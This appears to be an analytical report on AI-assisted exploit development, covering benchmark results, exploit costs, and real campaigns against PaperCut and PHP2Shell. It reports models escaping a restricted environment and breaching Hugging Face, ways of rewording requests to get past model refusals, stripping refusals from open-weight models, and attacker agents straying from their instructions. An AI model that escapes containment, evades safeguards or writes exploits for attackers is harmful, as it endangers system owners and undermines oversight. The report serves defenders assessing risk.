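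Saxe's prediction is probably right for criminals who already have as many victims as they can handle, and Chauvin's is probably right for targets that used to cost too much to attack. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Saxe suggests that AI might make criminals about three times as productive at breaking into networks, but he sees no reason to expect a ransomware gang to adopt AI faster than a large consulting firm.

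### Metasploit and Shodan

The security industry has had similar scares before. Metasploit, which HD Moore released in 2003, is a free collection of exploits with a program for running them. Shodan, a search engine launched in 2009, lists devices connected to the internet and often the software they run. Critics feared that these tools would let anyone break into anything. In January 2018 someone released AutoSploit, a program that automatically looked up targets in Shodan and attacked them with Metasploit. Many security researchers were alarmed, but no widely reported wave of attacks followed.

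In the step-time model, Shodan mainly shortens the search for targets, and Metasploit lets people reuse exploits that others have already written. Neither writes an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw. Writing that exploit was the slowest step, and it is the one AI would speed up. AI tools may also spread faster. According to a column in SC Media, Metasploit and similar tools took years to become standard among attackers, but attackers were using a free AI tool called CyberstrikeAI within weeks of researchers drawing attention to it.

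The threats behind the earlier scares were also real, and adapting to them took defenders years and was expensive. Elze recalls that criminals could cheaply rent Blackhole, a kit that attacked browsers automatically, and that such attacks became uneconomical only after browsers dropped Java and Flash, and Windows added more memory protections. Healey cites an estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion (in 2025 dollars) of damage between 1999 and 2004.

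Moore doesn't find the precedent reassuring. In *The shadow era*, published by his company, runZero, he argues that AI lets anyone write complex exploits and that patching in response to each new flaw no longer works. The company sells tools for finding exposed machines, so he has something to gain if people believe him.

### Defenders have the same tools

Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, expects AI to favour defenders eventually because it will write more secure software. Chauvin also expects AI to favour defenders in the long run. Until now, attackers and defenders have each searched a small part of the world's software, so attackers could find many flaws that defenders had missed. If AI lets defenders search nearly all of it, attackers will have few zero-days left to find.

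However, Chauvin expects a rough transition in 2026 and 2027, because every patch for software already in use also helps attackers. As defenders get better at finding flaws, attacks on owners who are slow to install patches could therefore increase for a while.

In a Reuters article published by Carrier Management (2026), a researcher with early access to Mythos Preview says finding flaws was already easy, and the hard part is checking, ranking and fixing them without breaking anything. Healey doubts that AI defences will soon reach hospital equipment, home routers and industrial machinery. Defenders' use of AI is a strong objection to the idea that attackers will always have the advantage, but a much weaker one to the claim that unpatched machines will soon be in more danger.

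### When nobody ordered the attack

The attacker in this argument has so far been a person using AI. A reader objected that Steinhardt's forecast covered people misusing a model but not a model acting on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A model takes the same time to build an exploit whether or not anyone has authorised it, and the same patch stops the exploit. Some other steps in an attack could be shorter if the model acts on its own, because it doesn't wait for a person to choose a target or approve the attack. According to ChinaTalk, Saxe thinks human approval slows many government operations today. He worries more about people who use AI to do harm than about accidents. He believes known precautions, such as better isolation and monitoring, would have prevented the recent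 escapes by models, but expects escapes to become harder to prevent as models improve.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the argument would be a rise in attacks on known flaws in the first day or two after a patch. VulnCheck's published figures are too coarse to show whether this has happened.

AI should also narrow the gap between how quickly attackers exploit easy flaws and hard ones. If they start to exploit memory-safety flaws as quickly as missing login checks, AI is a likely reason, because better detection or faster cataloguing probably wouldn't have that effect.

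If Chauvin is right, attackers should use a growing share of published flaws, including those in obscure products, and more of their victims should be small organisations. If that share stays near one or two per cent for several years after capable models become widely available, Saxe's explanation will look much more plausible. The argument would also fail if models could build exploits in hours but the first attacks on n-days came no sooner, because another step, or a lack of interest, would then be holding attackers back.

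The early figures support Saxe's argument. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations search for flaws with its Mythos Preview model. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* reports that the project had led to 126 published flaws and one confirmed attack. But these figures cover only the first half of 2026, when few attackers could have had access to such a capable model.

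## What AI models have done in exploit-writing tests

Researchers test how well AI models write exploits by giving them a known flaw in an isolated environment and checking what they can do with it. Scores have risen sharply since 2024, but the tests have also changed, so a score means little unless the reader knows what the model received and what it had to achieve.

### The first tests

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4, working as an agent with a set of tools, exploited 13 of the 15 known flaws they gave it (87 per cent). The other models they tried exploited none. Without the CVE descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited only one.

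Critics doubted that the agent had worked out the exploits itself. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists web search among the agent's tools, and exploits for many of the flaws were already online. The flaws were in programs such as Python packages and container software, and exploiting them took few of the steps that a memory-safety flaw requires. Fang and colleagues also kept the agent's instructions secret, so nobody else could repeat the test. The result was decent evidence that a model could turn a description of a flaw into a working attack, but it was a poor guide to how often a model would succeed.

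*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, by Ullah and colleagues, describes a much larger test from 2025. Their system, CVE-Genie, tried to rebuild the vulnerable software and demonstrate the flaw for 841 CVE records from 2024 and 2025. It succeeded for 428 of them, or 51 per cent, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. Money was no longer much of an obstacle at that price, although demonstrating a flaw on a test copy is closer to a proof of concept than to an attack.

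*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) reported more limited success. Agents could reproduce flaws in simple libraries but mostly failed on complex services, where several programs have to run together and a user may have to log in first.

Results on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, suggest that models have since improved a lot. Lee and Brumley report that the best agents exploited up to 13 per cent of the flaws in the original 2025 test. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the same 40 flaws to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. In a simple set-up, it exploited 34 when it had a description of the flaw and 20 when it had to find the flaw itself. With several copies working in parallel under a planner, it exploited all 40 with a description and 39 without one.

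Some of this gain may not reflect greater skill. CVE-Bench provides a web service that is already running, whereas the agents in 2025 failed partly because they had trouble setting one up. The flaws were also public long before developers trained GLM-5.2.

### From a patch to a crash

Triggering a known flaw has become quick and cheap, even in the Linux kernel. The system that Pu and colleagues built around OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max crashed the kernel for 56 of 100 known flaws. It spent an average of 19 minutes and $4 on each flaw, or about $7 per crash when failures are included. Every success came within 34 minutes, although the limit was ten hours, so more time would not have helped that model much. Repeated attempts at the failures raised the total to 64, with no further successes after the third run.

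The system did worst on race conditions, triggering 7 of 24, compared with 49 of the 76 other flaws. Vague descriptions of the fix made less difference. For 13 of the patches, the developers did not say in their message that anything could go wrong, and the system still triggered 6 of those flaws. Silent fixes can still be useful, because an attacker must first notice that a patch repairs a vulnerability, whereas the system had that information from the start.

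Anthropic's n-day study of June 2026, by Xiao and colleagues, tested whether models could trigger a flaw and whether they could gain control. The first part used 18 repaired flaws in SpiderMonkey, the component of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Each model received the change to the source code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and the program before and after the repair. The researchers removed the developers' own test from each patch because it could have shown how to trigger the flaw. The models had no internet access. A crash counted only if the same input did not crash the repaired version.

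With three attempts per flaw, Claude Mythos Preview crashed the program for 14 of the 18 flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 for 11, and the older Opus 4.5 for two. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and 13 crashes within 40 minutes, but the last took about three hours. These times assume that all the attempts run in parallel. If each crash took at least 12 minutes, producing 13 one after another would take at least 2.6 hours.

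In another test of 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. An attacker can retry after a failed attempt, but a model that succeeds the first time is faster and cheaper.

The second part of the study used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. The models had no source code, but they received the files from before and after each patch, Microsoft's advisory, and the output of standard reverse-engineering tools. They could test their programs on a running copy of Windows Server 2025, which the researchers had configured to crash at once if a program triggered a memory flaw. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. Its first crash came after 31 minutes. Opus 4.8 triggered 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 each. The times exclude about two hours that the reverse-engineering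 tools needed to prepare the files.

Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of these flaws as unlikely or less likely. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

### From a crash to control

The models differ far more in how often they can turn a crash into an exploit. To count as an exploit in the Firefox test, a program had to read a secret file that JavaScript normally can't reach. Mythos Preview did this for eight of the 18 flaws, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 exploited two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each.

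Mozilla published the fix for the first of these flaws 18 days before it released a version of Firefox that included the fix. An attacker with Mythos Preview could therefore have had an exploit more than two weeks before ordinary users could install the fix. This scenario is a reconstruction, because the researchers chose only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. A real attacker would also have had to find the right change among everything else Mozilla's developers had changed, whereas the model was given that change and its severity. The exploits also attacked SpiderMonkey running on its own, without the full browser's sandbox.

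On Windows, Mythos Preview achieved full privilege escalation through eight of the 21 flaws, for about $15,700. None of the public models exploited any. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 read and wrote kernel memory and found the addresses that Windows hides, but it could not combine these steps into an exploit.

Xiao and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that a lone operator can now turn a month of patches into working exploits "in a single afternoon", for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. The Windows flaws came from two months of patches, the model exploited 38 per cent of them, and the bill was nearly $16,000. Specialists had also built the test system, prepared the files and written the checks that confirmed each success. A more cautious but still alarming conclusion is that someone who can pay for a few dozen attempts and set up a test machine can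 expect several working exploits from a couple of months of Windows patches.

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Each model received the patch and up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. All nine models reached the repaired code for nearly every flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered 27 flaws and gained some control over memory inside V8's own sandbox for 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered 23 and gained such control for 16. Almost none of the public models' attempts got out of that sandbox, but Mythos Preview ran code of its choice for 18 of the 41 flaws, counting the best of three attempts.

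The public models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, where getting from the mistake to control over memory takes few steps. They had much more trouble with flaws in the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into machine instructions, because such a flaw may appear only when several stages of the translation happen in a certain order. Mythos Preview exploited both kinds.

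In a variant of the test, the software reminded models to keep going or to use their remaining turns well. This brought Mythos Preview's total across both variants to 21 of 41, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. GPT-5.5 ran its own code for one flaw when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. (Cheng and colleagues, writing a week later, credit it with two.)

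*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger collection of 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the models received a description and an input that triggered it, but not the patch, and had two hours to turn the input into an exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded for 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 for 120 and GPT-5.4 for 54. None of the other four models succeeded for more than 15.

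These figures count only exploits of the intended flaw. Mythos Preview obtained the secret that proved it had control 226 times and GPT-5.5 did so 210 times, so 31 and 43 per cent of their successes, respectively, used some other flaw. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw in nearby code. Sometimes it gave up on the intended flaw and searched the program for another. An attacker can use any flaw that works, so the lower figures understate the danger to an owner, but they are the right measure of how well a model can exploit the flaw that a particular patch fixes.

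### With protections on

ExploitGym's main results come from programs with their usual protections switched off. ExploitGym then repeated the successful tasks with protections such as address randomisation, stack canaries and V8's sandbox switched on. Successes fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview, from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5, and from 54 to 3 for GPT-5.4.

| Test | Conditions | Mythos Preview | Best public model tested |
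|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, 18 flaws | JavaScript engine outside the browser | 8 (44%) | 2 (11%) |
| Windows, 21 flaws | Protections on | 8 (38%) | 0 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | Protections on, no outer browser sandbox | 18 (44%) | 1 (2%) |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | Protections off | 157 (17%) | 120 (13%) |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | Protections on | 45 (5%) | 21 (2%) |

The last row is slightly too low because it leaves out any flaw that a model failed to exploit at first but might have exploited on a second try.

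ExploitBench and ExploitGym produced very different results for the same model attacking the same program. With V8's sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited 44 per cent of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench (18 of 41) and 9 per cent in ExploitGym (17 of 185). Part of the difference arises because ExploitBench counts the best of three attempts. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two out of three attempts on the flaws it could exploit, so a single attempt would have worked on about 12 of the 41, or 29 per cent.

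Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of flaws. ExploitBench takes its flaws from a manually maintained list of V8 exploits. Many of ExploitGym's come from automatic fuzzing, and some may be impossible to exploit. ExploitGym also withholds the patch, which an attacker would have. Neither percentage therefore measures what share of next month's patches a model could turn into exploits. The Windows test comes closest, but it covers only 21 flaws, all privilege escalations.

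When Wang, Schiller and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 found almost no new exploits after the first half-hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding them at the end. Across all runs, including the long ones, the models exploited 239 of the 898 flaws.

An exploit that works in a test is also not ready for use in a real attack. Lee and Brumley do not check whether an exploit would work when the attacker is unsure which version of the software the target runs, or whether it would get past software that watches for attacks. They do require the exploit to succeed in three rounds with memory arranged differently each time, which is stricter than most tests.

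### What an exploit costs

The reports usually give the cost of an attempt. Dividing a model's total bill by its successes gives a fairer price, because it includes the failures:

| Test | Model | Result paid for | Approximate cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Crash | $7 |
| Windows | Claude Mythos Preview | Crash | $120 |
| ExploitGym, protections off | GPT-5.5 | Exploit | $260 |
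| ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview | Exploit | $1,400 |
| Windows | Claude Mythos Preview | Exploit | $2,000 |

On Windows, gaining control cost about 16 times as much as causing a crash. ExploitBench's figure of $1,400 is based on an average of $204 per attempt and three attempts at each flaw. It is well below the $10,000 Google offers for such an exploit.

These prices exclude the cost of the work that went into building the test systems, which matters less to an attacker who uses the same system many times. Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to the model's skill. GPT-5.5 did about as well on ExploitBench through Codex, at $10 per attempt, as it did with reminders, at $67 per attempt.

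### Did the models know the answers?

A model that has read a published exploit may be able to repeat it but not write a new one. Researchers can check for this by testing models on flaws disclosed after their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data end. All 21 Windows flaws were more recent than the cutoffs of the models tested, so the models could not have copied the eight exploits from memory. Xiao and colleagues do not say that the Firefox flaws were also more recent than the cutoffs.

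Pu and colleagues' system triggered 59 per cent of the Linux flaws patched before the cutoff and 52 per cent of those patched after it. The difference could easily be due to chance. But with only 100 flaws, the comparison could also have missed a real advantage of 20 percentage points for the older ones.

ExploitBench is more exposed to this problem because its flaws are public and people have written about how to exploit some of them. Half of Mythos Preview's 18 successes came from a group of older flaws. To prevent copying, Lee and Brumley rearranged memory in each round so that an exploit containing a fixed address would fail. Models submitted 429 programs with such addresses and got no credit for them. This stops a model from succeeding by copying an exploit word for word, but the model can still use a method it remembers.

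One of Mythos Preview's successes is hard to explain by memorization. The known exploits for a V8 flaw from 2023 worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. It used an approach that Lee had once discussed with the person who wrote an existing exploit. They had dismissed the approach as too complicated, and nobody had published it.

A smaller example from ExploitGym concerns a flaw reported in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's cutoff. The five-line input supplied with it crashed only a special version of V8 that developers use for testing, and caused a harmless error message on the normal version. GPT-5.4 identified the underlying fault, found another way to trigger it, and progressed from reading a few stray bytes to running a program of its choice, but it failed when the protections were on.

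Models use published exploitation techniques, as people do. This raises their test scores, and it helps attackers who use the models just as much.

### Fifty-one minutes for Drupal

Most of these tests used patches that were months old, but the security company Miggo ran its Drupal trial on the evening the patch came out, 20 May 2026. According to Miggo's *The Death of Patch-First*, its staff set Claude to watch the project's source code and went to dinner. When they returned, Claude had identified the important change, set up a vulnerable copy of Drupal and built most of an attack on it. A person then helped it past a syntax problem in the injected text, and it had a working exploit 51 minutes after the patch came out.

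The DropTimes' *Miggo Reports 51-Minute AI Exploit Test for Drupal CVE-2026-9082* says the model cost less than $10 to run. Itai Goldman, Miggo's technology chief, estimates in SC Media that an expert in such systems would have needed at least a couple of days. If that means two eight-hour working days, Claude was about 19 times as fast. This compares a measured time with a guess from Miggo, which sells protection for unpatched systems.

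The flaw also suited the test because it was an SQL injection, so an exploit didn't have to get around memory protections. Miggo describes using the flaw to query the database, which falls short of taking over the server. Attackers had the same advance notice as Miggo, and Drupal reported attempts to exploit the flaw within two days of the patch, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Security Advisories Highlight Need for AI Code Governance*.

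The trial is one case, and Miggo might not have publicised a failure. But it covers steps that the larger tests leave out: noticing the patch, picking out the relevant change and building something to attack. Claude did all three without help. For simple flaws in open-source web software, an hour from patch to exploit seems a realistic figure rather than a freak result. (Anand's React exploit, at 30 minutes, points the same way.)

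### Who ran the tests

Anthropic designed, ran and graded the Firefox and Windows tests of its own models. It had also restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at writing exploits, so impressive results help justify that decision as well as promote the product. Outsiders can't repeat the tests without access to the model.

The two academic benchmarks offer a partial check. Anthropic ran the Claude models for ExploitBench too, but a program decided whether each attempt succeeded, and Lee and Brumley then verified the results and transcripts. ExploitGym relies on an AI judge to decide whether an exploit used the intended flaw. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the only judge was Claude, which agreed with human experts in 56 of 58 cases and accepted exploits of an unrelated flaw in the other two. At that error rate, a few of the 157 successes could be misclassified.

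The two accounts of ExploitGym also differ on the instructions. Cheng and colleagues write that all models received identical prompts, whereas Wang, Schiller and colleagues mention that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. This makes Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 a little less certain, but it doesn't change the broader finding much, because two companies' models each exploited more than a hundred real flaws and the next best model exploited about half as many.

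### Models released since June

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Later results suggest that this was, if anything, too slow. Wang, Guo and colleagues list scores on a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks, in which models mostly had six hours per task:

| Model | Flaws exploited | Share of 869 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 293 | 34% |
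| Claude Mythos 5 | 247 | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 130 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 129 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61 | 7% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 39 | 4% |

The longer limit explains little of the progress, since it raised GPT-5.5's total only from 120 to 129 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 61. GLM-5.1, the open-weight model in the original test, exploited four flaws. Its successor GLM-5.3 caught up with GPT-5.5, one of the two best models in May.

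The best results have not become cheaper. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on all 869 tasks would cost about $128,000, or $436 for each flaw it exploited. To get more out of cheaper models, Wang, Guo and colleagues used a planner-and-helpers system. Running with GLM-5.3, it exploited 157 flaws at about $65 each. They chose the 485 tasks for this run by hand, so the success rate and price are weak evidence about the whole collection, but the total for the whole collection can't be lower than 157. With up to eight hours per task instead of two, a better system around an open-weight model was enough to match the number that made Mythos Preview remarkable half a year earlier.

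OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which the security company Irregular produced with OpenAI, describes a different kind of test, made up of 226 challenges on current software and devices. The model received a goal, such as running code on a database server, but no flaw to start from. Astra met 86 of the goals, and GPT-5.6 Sol met 34. Astra also found several zero-days, including a memory-safety flaw in a popular database system that let it run commands on the server.

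Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Human predictions of difficulty are evidently a poor guide to what these models can do, although neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty group. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's exploit for a browser's JavaScript engine worked, but the browser's sandbox was switched off.

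Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, succeeding on 52 per cent of such tasks compared with 51 per cent, although it solved every exploitation task in the same set at every attempt. If this holds outside the laboratory, attackers with new models will get exploits sooner but will still have trouble using them unnoticed.

### What the safeguards block

Nearly all these scores come from models with their developers' safeguards switched off. Anthropic did this for its public models in the Firefox and Windows tests, and the companies did the same for ExploitGym through their programmes for approved security researchers. Members of the public would get different results on the same tasks. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal filters back on for GPT-5.5, it produced no exploits. The filters stopped 88 per cent of the attempts before the model had used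 any tools, and the rest got no further than initial exploration.

That test used the ordinary instructions and made no attempt to disguise the purpose. A determined attacker would rephrase the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or claim to be a defender. Chen and colleagues found that the refusals developers train into a model can be easy to get around. GPT-5 refused more than 82 per cent of their requests for exploits, but the later GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer than 10 per cent after the researchers made small changes to the wording. These were single requests rather than long tasks with tools, and OpenAI's filters work separately from the model's own refusals, so the figures don't show how easily someone could get past the filters.

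Filters work only while the developer runs the model. GLM-5.1 refused 23 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse, and no company sees what they then ask it to do.

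## AI-built exploits in real attacks

In a laboratory test, software can check whether an exploit worked, but in a real attack, a defender may see only a strange request arriving at a server. News reports often use "exploitation" for very different things: scanning, which is asking machines what software they run; attempts, which are sending an exploit or something intended as one; and breaches, in which the exploit worked. One person with a simple script can make a million attempts, and none will succeed if the exploit is bad.

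### PaperCut

In August 2026, attackers were combining two flaws in PaperCut NG and MF, programs that schools and companies use to manage printing. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) explains that a visitor could request one page while running a function from another, and that PaperCut checked only whether the visitor was allowed to see the first page. A stranger could therefore change the program's settings. The second flaw let anyone who controlled certain settings run code, by default with full control of the Windows server.

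Both flaws were zero-days. The maker could reproduce the problem only with information from a university's security team, according to Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026). SC Media reports that the security company Huntress had seen attacks on two of its customers by 27 August, when the advisory came out. The time to exploit was already negative before any known AI agent became involved.

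The agents belonged to a later attacker, probably a Russian speaker. GreyNoise (2026), a company that runs decoys to observe attackers, reconstructed what the agents did. The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside OpenAI's Codex tool. The patch times below come from PaperCut's (2026) security bulletin, converted from Australian time.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August, 16:10 | PaperCut releases its first emergency patch |
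| 28 August, 10:42 | PaperCut releases a second one |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and the old and new versions |
| 31 August, 15:54 | The agents compare the versions and develop exploits |
| 31 August, 16:35 | They build a test network with a vulnerable server |
| 31 August, 18:39 | They run code on a first victim's server, in Australia |
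| 31 August, 21:00 | They have full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:22 | PaperCut releases a third emergency patch |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass attack begins |
| 2 September, 15:45 | The agents breach the last of at least 440 servers |

The attacker started work almost 95 hours after the first patch and breached the first victim less than four hours later. Starting immediately would have brought the first breach forward by almost four days, whereas even a model that worked instantly would have brought it forward by less than four hours. Nobody has explained the delay, but GreyNoise had seen the same server attacking other companies' products since early July, so the attacker may have been busy.

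The four hours also don't cleanly measure how long a model needs to turn a patch into an exploit, because the agents began by searching for public exploits. Rapid7 had already been describing the flaws since 28 August, and had reported on 31 August that Metasploit, a free collection of exploits, included a module for attacking them. The agents did compare the two versions and reproduce the flaw themselves, according to Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which is based on files the attacker left in a publicly accessible folder. The agents later switched to the Metasploit module for servers where their own exploit was unreliable.

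During the mass attack, the agents breached 11 organisations in 26 seconds, a rate of about 1,500 an hour. But they breached only 78 in the first hour and averaged about 14 servers an hour over the whole attack. The burst came from starting many prepared attacks at once, which ordinary software can do. Blackpoint Cyber says the same about the program that attacked up to 200 targets at a time.

AI seems to have contributed more to the work around the exploit than to the exploit itself. The agents investigated why attacks had failed, changed the code, sorted the remaining targets and left notes for later sessions to continue from. In one case, their software had wrongly recorded attacks as successful because it found the phrase meaning "success" in the text of its own command, and the agents corrected the check before continuing. A person could do all this too, but it would be tedious with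 several hundred targets.

### What stopped the agents

The 440 servers belonged to 395 organisations in 48 countries, plus some victims that GreyNoise couldn't identify. The agents collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of the servers, and deeper secrets of the operating system or network from 147. They gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, or 3 per cent. Gaining that control took them between five and 144 minutes.

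Blackpoint Cyber recovered a list in which the agents had sorted 291 failures by cause:

| What went wrong | Targets |
|---|---|
| The attack ran but the expected result never appeared | 161 |
| The agents could run code but couldn't create an administrator account | 60 |
| The server didn't accept the changed settings | 56 |
| The connection timed out | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

Most of the 60 failures to create an account had ordinary causes. Windows denied permission in 19 cases, at least 17 servers couldn't reach the network's central account system, and seven weren't running Windows. Elsewhere, security software blocked the agents' tools, and Cloudflare's web traffic filter stopped at least one attack before it reached PaperCut. None of these defences was designed for AI, and the agents found ways around some of them. When large transfers failed, for example, they copied the data in smaller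 pieces.

But the 3 per cent figure makes the defences look better than they were. GreyNoise notes that the attacker didn't follow up every breach immediately, and some victims might have lost control of their networks if the attacker had spent more time on them.

Patching didn't offer reliable protection at first. The third emergency patch came out eight minutes before the mass attack, and Rapid7 warned that anyone with only the first or second was not fully protected. It's unclear whether these agents could get past the second patch. The hurried patches also broke some customers' login systems and had the same version number as the flawed software, so the program couldn't detect whether it was up to date. PaperCut had also told owners to block access from the internet, which would have kept these agents out regardless of the patch. By 10 September, reports of new breaches had slowed considerably.

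How much the agents did on their own depends partly on how autonomy is defined. GreyNoise told SC Media that "the overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a few apparent human interruptions (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026)). Blackpoint Cyber writes that the campaign is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation, and quotes notes in which an assistant refers to requests from its user. The accounts are compatible if a person chose the product and the goal, and the agents did most of the remaining work.

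The attacker may not have fully controlled the agents either. The agents had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 breached servers were in countries on the list, nine of them in South Africa. GreyNoise thinks the agents deviated from their instructions, but an error in the software that matched IP addresses to countries could also explain these breaches.

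### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers patched two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that the cause was a memory-safety error. When PHP ran out of memory, it abandoned its current task and jumped to its clean-up code, which treated any half-built data as complete.

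Researchers at the security company Calif discovered the flaws in August with an AI model's help, although a person decided where to look, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Tom's Hardware names the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not considered it urgent.

The embargo failed. Details leaked two days early, and the security company Chainguard published software containing the fixes a few hours before the planned release. Amazon had already recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on one of its decoys on 17 October, four days before the disclosure. The attempt came through a commercial service that hides the sender's address, and Amazon doesn't know how the sender learned of the flaws (TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before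 fix* (2026)).

No evidence ties this first attempt to AI. Someone who knew about the flaw before it was public may have leaked it, or the attacker may have found it independently, with or without an AI model. AI's documented role in finding the flaws in August doesn't help decide between these explanations.

Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before the patch was announced, tens of thousands within an hour of disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* reports that the total had reached millions by 22 October. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that couldn't patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan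 Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia did so, and Australia's cyber-security agency took down the website that carried its own advice.

Two companies then withdrew early reports of breaches. Sophos, a security company, had announced a successful attack on a customer but withdrew the claim on 22 October after finding only scanning and failed attempts (ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*). On 23 October Unit 42, the research team of the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency. It retracted the statement two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

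The first solid evidence that attackers had succeeded came on 24 October, when Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI search company Perplexity, saw them run commands 35 times on three of his decoy servers (Clubic's *PHP2Shell*). The attackers had first made PHP reveal part of its memory, then used that information to calculate an address. Karimi had set up the servers to make this easy, so his finding proves that the method works, but not that it would work on an ordinary website. CISA added the flaws to its catalogue on 26 October.

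Attackers soon used PHP2Shell against real victims. Dream, a security company, recovered files from a group it links to China that had attacked one type of firewall with PHP built in. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* reports that the group found 19,000 of these firewalls on the internet, identified 240 as vulnerable and broke into 24. The group also breached an internal server at an organisation affiliated with the US government. PHP2Shell alone didn't give the attackers full control of a firewall, so they combined it with a Linux privilege-escalation flaw that had been public since May.

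About three weeks after the patch, attackers had made millions of attempts, but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, mostly on Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet, according to Daniel Card, a consultant quoted by ITPro. More break-ins may emerge. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that breaches usually come to light weeks or months later, once investigators have finished their work. A wave of attacks that defaced or disabled websites would probably have been noticed much sooner than quiet theft.

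### Why PaperCut fell and most PHP sites did not

| | PaperCut | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle for an attacker | Few, once the missing check was known | Finding the right memory addresses |
| Must the exploit match the exact build? | No | Yes |
| Possible targets | 4,107 addresses on the attacker's longest list | 32.5 million services still vulnerable after almost a week |
| Confirmed breaches | At least 440 servers in one campaign | A handful of incidents, one with 25 servers |

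Patching can't explain the difference, because attackers clearly had plenty of targets left. Of the PHP services that reported their version, about three-quarters were still vulnerable almost a week after disclosure, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). The count is imprecise, because some Linux distributions repair PHP without changing its version number and more than 60 million other services don't report a version.

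The better explanation is reliability. The missing check in PaperCut behaved the same way on every installation, so an exploit that worked in the test network had a good chance of working elsewhere. To use PHP2Shell, an attacker had to get past address randomisation and know how a particular build of PHP arranges its memory. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar that most of the public exploits didn't work reliably on real systems, and that AI had written many of them. AI may therefore have added many attempts but very few breaches.

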